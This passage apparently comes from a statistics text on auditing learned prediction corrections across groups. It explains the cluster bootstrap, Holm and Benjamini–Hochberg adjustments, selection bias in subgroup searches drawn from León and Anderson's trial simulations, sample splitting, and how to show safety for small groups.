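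1. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep every record of each cluster, and count a cluster twice if it comes up twice.
2. Calculate the average realized benefit from these records.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Trotta used this method for the cropland comparison, grouping stations within 10 kilometres of each other into one cluster. The 3,234 records formed only 24 clusters. With so few, the interval is itself rather uncertain, and with only one, the bootstrap can't produce an interval at all. The 32 records from the cotton field form one cluster, so they show that a severe failure happened there but not how often to expect one elsewhere. The six Saharan dust events also count as one cluster because they came from the same cloud.

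Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster, because they often share a mistake. Dey and colleagues show that a test treating them as independent can therefore reject a correctly calibrated score.

### False alarms from testing many groups

Suppose a correction has no effect on any of 20 groups, and an analyst tests each one independently at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

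1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The *Holm adjustment* lowers this to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It uses each test's *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true change is zero. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and flags only the groups before it.

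| Group | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.0026 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| C | 0.0040 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| 17 others | above 0.05 | – | – |

The differences for groups A and B are significant here after the Holm correction. None of Trotta's 40 planned comparisons was significant after the same correction. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.126, which corresponds to an unadjusted value of about 0.003. That unadjusted value would look convincing if it came from the only comparison.

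The limits have to account for every test, including those the analyst doesn't report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore adjusts for all the comparisons it runs. The adjustment also makes real failures harder to detect. If one group among 20 is affected, detecting the failure with 80% power takes about 373 records from that group instead of 196.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Holm. It finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is within its limit and flags every group up to that point, so it would also flag group C. When the tests are independent, it keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5% or less. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this is enough for flagging groups, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly clearing one. *Tolerance-Based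 Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no group is affected, every flag is a false alarm, so the expected share of false alarms equals the chance of flagging any group. In that case, the procedure is as strict as Holm about false alarms.

Auditors can also test whether a difference exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of zero, as *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does. This prevents a trivial difference in a very large group from being flagged as a failure.

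### Why the worst-looking group is exaggerated

Holm's method helps decide which groups to flag, but it doesn't adjust the size of the estimated harm. Suppose each of 20 unaffected groups has 196 records and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. Each group's average then has a standard error of 0.07, and the worst-looking group will typically show a harm of about 0.13 even though the true harm is zero. A group that the learned correction really harmed is also more likely to look worst if chance has exaggerated the harm. This may have inflated the increase on the Prealgebra problems, since Prealgebra is one of seven subjects in that set.

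Medical researchers face this problem when they search a trial for patients whom a treatment harms even though it helps on average. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, measured the exaggeration in simulated trials based on a real breast cancer study. The trials included a group of patients for whom the treatment was harmful or useless, while everyone else benefited. León and Anderson simulated 2,000 trials in each of 18 settings and used three search methods to look for a harmed group among those defined by one or two cutoffs, such as a high tumour grade and a low hormone-receptor level.

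The measure of harm was the hazard ratio, the rate of relapse or death with the treatment divided by the rate without it. Before adjustment, the estimates for the selected groups had a relative bias of 0.10 to 1.10, depending on the setting and the search method. With a relative bias of 1.10, the estimates average 2.1 when the true ratio is 1, meaning no effect. The nominal 95% lower bounds should have been below the true value in about 95% of the runs that selected a group, but they were below it in only 14% to 89%.

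To estimate the exaggeration, León and Anderson make randomly reweighted copies of the data, apply the selection rule again to each copy, and measure how much the reweighting alone raised the selected group's estimate. They subtract the average increase from the original estimate and use similar simulations to set the bound. The relative bias fell to between −0.03 and 0.33, and the bounds were right in 82.5% to 97.4% of runs.

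In the real breast cancer study, the treatment reduced the overall rate of relapse or death by about 30%. One search found a subgroup of 75 of the 686 patients with a hazard ratio of 2.22, which suggested that the treatment harmed them. The adjustment lowered the ratio to 1.28, with a lower bound of 0.63. A ratio below 1 indicates benefit, so the treatment may even have helped these patients.

Adjusting the estimate doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. In an earlier set of simulations in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, León and Anderson (2026) planted a group for whom the treatment made no difference. The three search methods still reported a harmed group in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. The October paper therefore adds a stricter threshold for reporting any group.

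### When the correction plays the part of the treatment

The exaggeration comes from picking an extreme value out of many noisy estimates, so it arises with learned corrections as well as with drugs. A correction's effect is easier to measure because an analyst can run the base predictor and the corrected predictor on the same record and see both errors, whereas a drug trial has to compare different people because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't.

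The numbers from the simulations don't carry over. They depend on the size of the trials, the selection rule and the hazard ratio, and paired differences often contain less noise, which leaves less room for exaggeration. The adjustment also relies on conditions that an audit of a correction may not meet:

- The list of candidate groups has to be fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Cutoffs on humidity or age satisfy this, but the spotlight draws its regions from the errors themselves. The search method in the October simulations that used outcomes to propose its groups had the least reliable bounds.
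- The records have to be independent. With several records per site, the analyst would need to reweight whole sites together, which León and Anderson did not test.
- No single record can dominate a group's estimate. A few absurd corrections like those at the cotton field would violate this.

As with any other test of a correction, the records must also be new to it.

### Searching one half and testing the other

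Sample splitting avoids the exaggeration without a special adjustment by searching for groups in one half of the data and measuring them in the other. If the halves are independent, chance errors in the first can't affect the second, so an ordinary paired test is valid however the groups were found, even by a neural network. All the records from a site or person must go into the same half.

If the search proposes three groups out of thousands, the Holm adjustment in the second half needs to count only those three. But to have 196 of a group's records in the second half, the full dataset needs about 392 records from that group, or 3,920 records in total if the group is 10% of the population. The search also has less data, so it may miss a small group or draw its boundary badly.

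León and Anderson's adjustment uses all the data for both steps, but it leaves some bias, and its full guarantee holds only for a fixed list of groups. They mention independent samples as an alternative for other kinds of search but don't test them, so their simulations don't show which approach is more accurate. For groups found by a flexible search, splitting the data is safer if there are enough records.

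Searching all the data for a harmed group and then checking that the harm appears in both halves does not provide independent confirmation. One of the search methods requires a group's harm to appear in both halves in at least 90% of random splits. León and Anderson show that this requirement is nearly the same as a single one-sided test at the 5% level on all the data.

### No significant harm in a small group

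A test can also miss real harm. If a correction raises the average error by 0.2 in a group with only 20 independent records, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the test detects the harm only about one time in seven. Even if the observed change is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to +0.44, so the data are compatible with harm more than twice as large.

To show that a correction is safe for a group, an analyst has to choose the largest acceptable harm in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If that limit is 0.2 and the true change is zero, a group with 196 independent records has an 80% chance of passing. A group with 20 records would pass about one time in seven, so a table should report its wide interval rather than "no significant difference".

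In Fiedler's study of language-model judges, a test found no significant difference between the judges' error rates for the two systems in maths, law and engineering. Anyone who therefore used one correction for both systems would have made all six estimates worse.
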